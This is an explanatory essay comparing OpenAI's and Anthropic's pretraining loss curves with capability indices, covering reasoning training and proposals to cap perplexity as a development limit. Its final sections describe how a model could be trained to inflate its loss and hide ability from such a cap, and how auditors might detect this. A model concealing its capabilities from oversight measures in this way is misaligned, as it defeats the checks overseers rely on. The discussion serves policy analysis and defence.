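The ratio of 7.1 is imprecise because the slope of the first line depends heavily on how the fit treats the oldest model. GPT-4 came out only months after GPT-3.5, yet its loss was about 0.08 lower, more than the entire fall of about 0.07 that the first line implies between late 2022 and February 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the method.

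After GPT-4, the series is nearly flat for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from GPT-4's. The exception in that period was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. OpenAI could evidently train a base model with a much lower loss than GPT-5.2's well before it released GPT-5.2. So the series partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to release, and a company that follows a large, expensive model with a smaller one will seem to go backwards.

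Measurement error could explain some of the pattern. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published values correct for this. If a new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a higher loss per token, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. A score of 0.91 would become about 0.96. An error that large equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate, so it could hide a real improvement in 2024, but it would not by itself produce a fall in 2026.

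Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One of his concerns is that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code without making them better at everything else. This worry is reasonable, because results from Patel and Han and from Roberts and colleagues show that the choice of training text can lower the loss on one kind of text and raise it on another. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

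Some evidence weighs against the concern about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of publicly available base models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training cutoffs. The three sets of scores correlated strongly. However, these models came from other developers, and OpenAI may have changed its data mix more sharply than they did.

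### New progress or delayed progress?

If the break is real, it could mean that pretraining research has become permanently faster, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. Pachocki thinks a similar wave of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that he expects AI to contribute to them.

A less dramatic reading is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. A very large training run takes about three or four months by outside estimates, so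 OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated improvements, and then train a still larger model on unused computing capacity.

On this reading, part of the steep fall is a one-off, so extrapolating it would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the leading explanation, and criticises METR for not including it among its hypotheses.

Anthropic's figures partly support both sides. After Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, METR added a comment to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain an acceleration at Anthropic, but it could explain why OpenAI's was so much sharper.

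The comparison can only be rough because each company measures loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, says that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even the slopes are not fully comparable, since the same improvement in a model may lower the loss more on one codebase than on another.

### How reinforcement learning adds ability

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems instead of predicting existing text. For a mathematics problem, it might write 50 solutions. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful solutions more likely. For programming problems, the program can check solutions by running the code. The model can learn to check its work or try another method when the first one fails, even if such behaviour was rare in its pretraining text.

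None of this changes the base model's loss, which OpenAI measures separately. Writing more tokens before answering can also make the trained model much more likely to be right, but as Pachocki acknowledges in his post, this extra reasoning does not reduce the base model's perplexity.

OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Epoch AI describes it as a likely successor to GPT-4o that went through "reasoning training", in which OpenAI fine-tuned its chain of thought and improved it with reinforcement learning. Without a large increase in training compute, o1 did far better than GPT-4o on hard science questions and competition mathematics.

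Lorica gives a striking comparison between GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He does not name the scale. oaoage traces the numbers to Kaplan's post and labels them AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results on many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI's public scores for the same models are similar:

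| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About the same for all three | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same for all three | 140 | 141.8 |

On the public index, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 18 points instead of 22, still far larger than the uncertainty in either score. The equal losses are unsurprising if o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o's base model or very similar ones.

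GPT-4.5 had the lowest pretraining loss of the four OpenAI models but scored well below o1 and o3, so ranking all four by loss would have put the wrong model first. It had both a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, which also had no reasoning training. That fits Kaplan's view that loss predicts how strong a model is after pretraining alone.

Over longer periods, models' abilities can improve substantially with little change in loss. GPT-4 scored 126 on the public index and GPT-5.2 scored 153, although their losses were close. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5 at a similar loss.

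Pachocki could reply that the ability was latent in the base model and reinforcement learning only drew it out. Raschka describes the stages similarly, with pretraining supplying knowledge and later training giving the model access to it. Even if this is right, loss would predict a model's potential rather than what it can do now. The flat part of OpenAI's series suggests that a base model with a loss of around 0.90 has the potential to score at least 153, but nobody could have predicted that score from a loss curve in 2023.

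Epoch AI estimates that until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. It estimates that reasoning techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute would have a loss about 0.08 higher than Chinchilla's. On Epoch AI's estimate, a model with reasoning training could therefore be as capable as one without it, despite having quite a bit higher loss.

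### Separating loss from everything else

Ivanov tried to measure how much ability changes over time when loss stays the same. He measured the log-perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, adjusting for differences between tokenisers. The reasoning models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted a linear formula across the models to predict ECI score from this loss and the release date.

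At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rate at fixed loss was 52% of the overall rate.

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, but it uses the date as well as loss, so that figure does not show that loss alone is a good predictor. The date stands in for better reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and anything else that improved over those 18 months. The sample of 19 models is also small, and Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. This is still the most useful estimate so far, because it uses the same measure of loss for every model and quantifies an effect that the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 only illustrates.

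### Why the ability indices show no break

The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss apparently did not produce a jump in test results, as it should have if loss and ability moved together. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index.

The public ECI scores for OpenAI's standard models are consistent with this, at least until the summer. They rose from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or about 13.5 points a year. Epoch AI's trend for the best reasoning models since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

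METR suggested an explanation in a note on 5 December. Models differ in how good their base models are and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and progress in either can raise benchmark scores. According to Techkoll, METR proposed that the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Models can use output tokens flexibly in both indices, so the scores reflect the combined effect of the two factors.

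As an example with invented numbers, suppose that from 2024 to 2025 better pretraining added 2 points a year to the index and better use of tokens added 12. If they added 10 and 4 in 2026, the index would still rise by 14 points a year, but the loss would fall much faster than before.

This explanation would reconcile the data, but only if progress in using tokens slowed down just as progress in pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and computing capacity from token use to pretraining. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports.

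The indices may also be getting less precise for the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% confidence interval is 3.4 points wide for GPT-5.2 and 5.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An acceleration would be easy to miss if only a few tests were hard enough to distinguish between the newest models.

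Models' abilities began improving faster in 2024, with no corresponding change in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that it was really OpenAI's models that sped up. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

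That suggestion fits Kaplan's account. According to Techkoll, he wrote that reinforcement learning at scale brought large gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss. If the suggestion is right, the clearest accelerations in ability at both companies had the same cause, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. A limit on loss works only if models above it are reliably less capable than models below it. A limit of 0.89 would have failed this test, because it would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, which is less capable.

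This is one of three drawbacks that Kaplan raises. A developer can also change the number by adjusting the training mix or the test format, without changing what the model can do. Finally, a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be riskier than the pretraining it replaced. Kaplan would therefore track several measures together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

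*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a very capable model could have a high loss. Such a model could be built never to produce the letter "Z". It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite.

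Milder versions would be harder to notice. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to just 1% of the correct tokens and predicted the rest as before, its loss would rise from 0.76 to about 0.89, which would undo most of a year's progress at the recent rate. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They admit that what counts as cheating may be unclear, since a developer could have good reasons to change its tokeniser or to train on something other than next-token prediction.

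Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, still think the limit would be worth having, though incomplete. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them for when the limit ended. They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If so, the most important gains in ability could still happen even if pretraining loss stopped falling.

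Ivanov's estimate implies that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. But the estimate comes from a period with no cap, when developers were free to divide their effort between pretraining and everything else. A cap would give them a strong reason to improve abilities without lowering loss, so the relationship he measured might no longer hold.

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself names four difficulties: labs are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to practical tests of danger, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor, or irreducible loss. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.70, the same fall would have removed 71%, leaving little to gain. Arora and Goyal's theory connects skills to the avoidable loss, so applying even that argument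 requires knowing the floor as well as the total loss.

Comparison between labs is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare a shared dataset, and Ivanov's adjustment for different tokenisers is one way to score very different models on the same text.

### Base models and their descendants

Measuring loss on a shared dataset would still give only one number per model, and neither company's series includes measurements of internal patterns. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters and so may change its circuits, but the recorded loss is still the base model's.

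We don't know whether o1 has circuits that GPT-4o lacks or makes better use of the same ones. Outsiders cannot examine the circuits of either model, but they could study Ivanov's open-weight models, whose base versions are also available. If researchers found the circuit for a reasoning task in one of these models, they could look for it in the base version and test whether removing it had the same effect in both.
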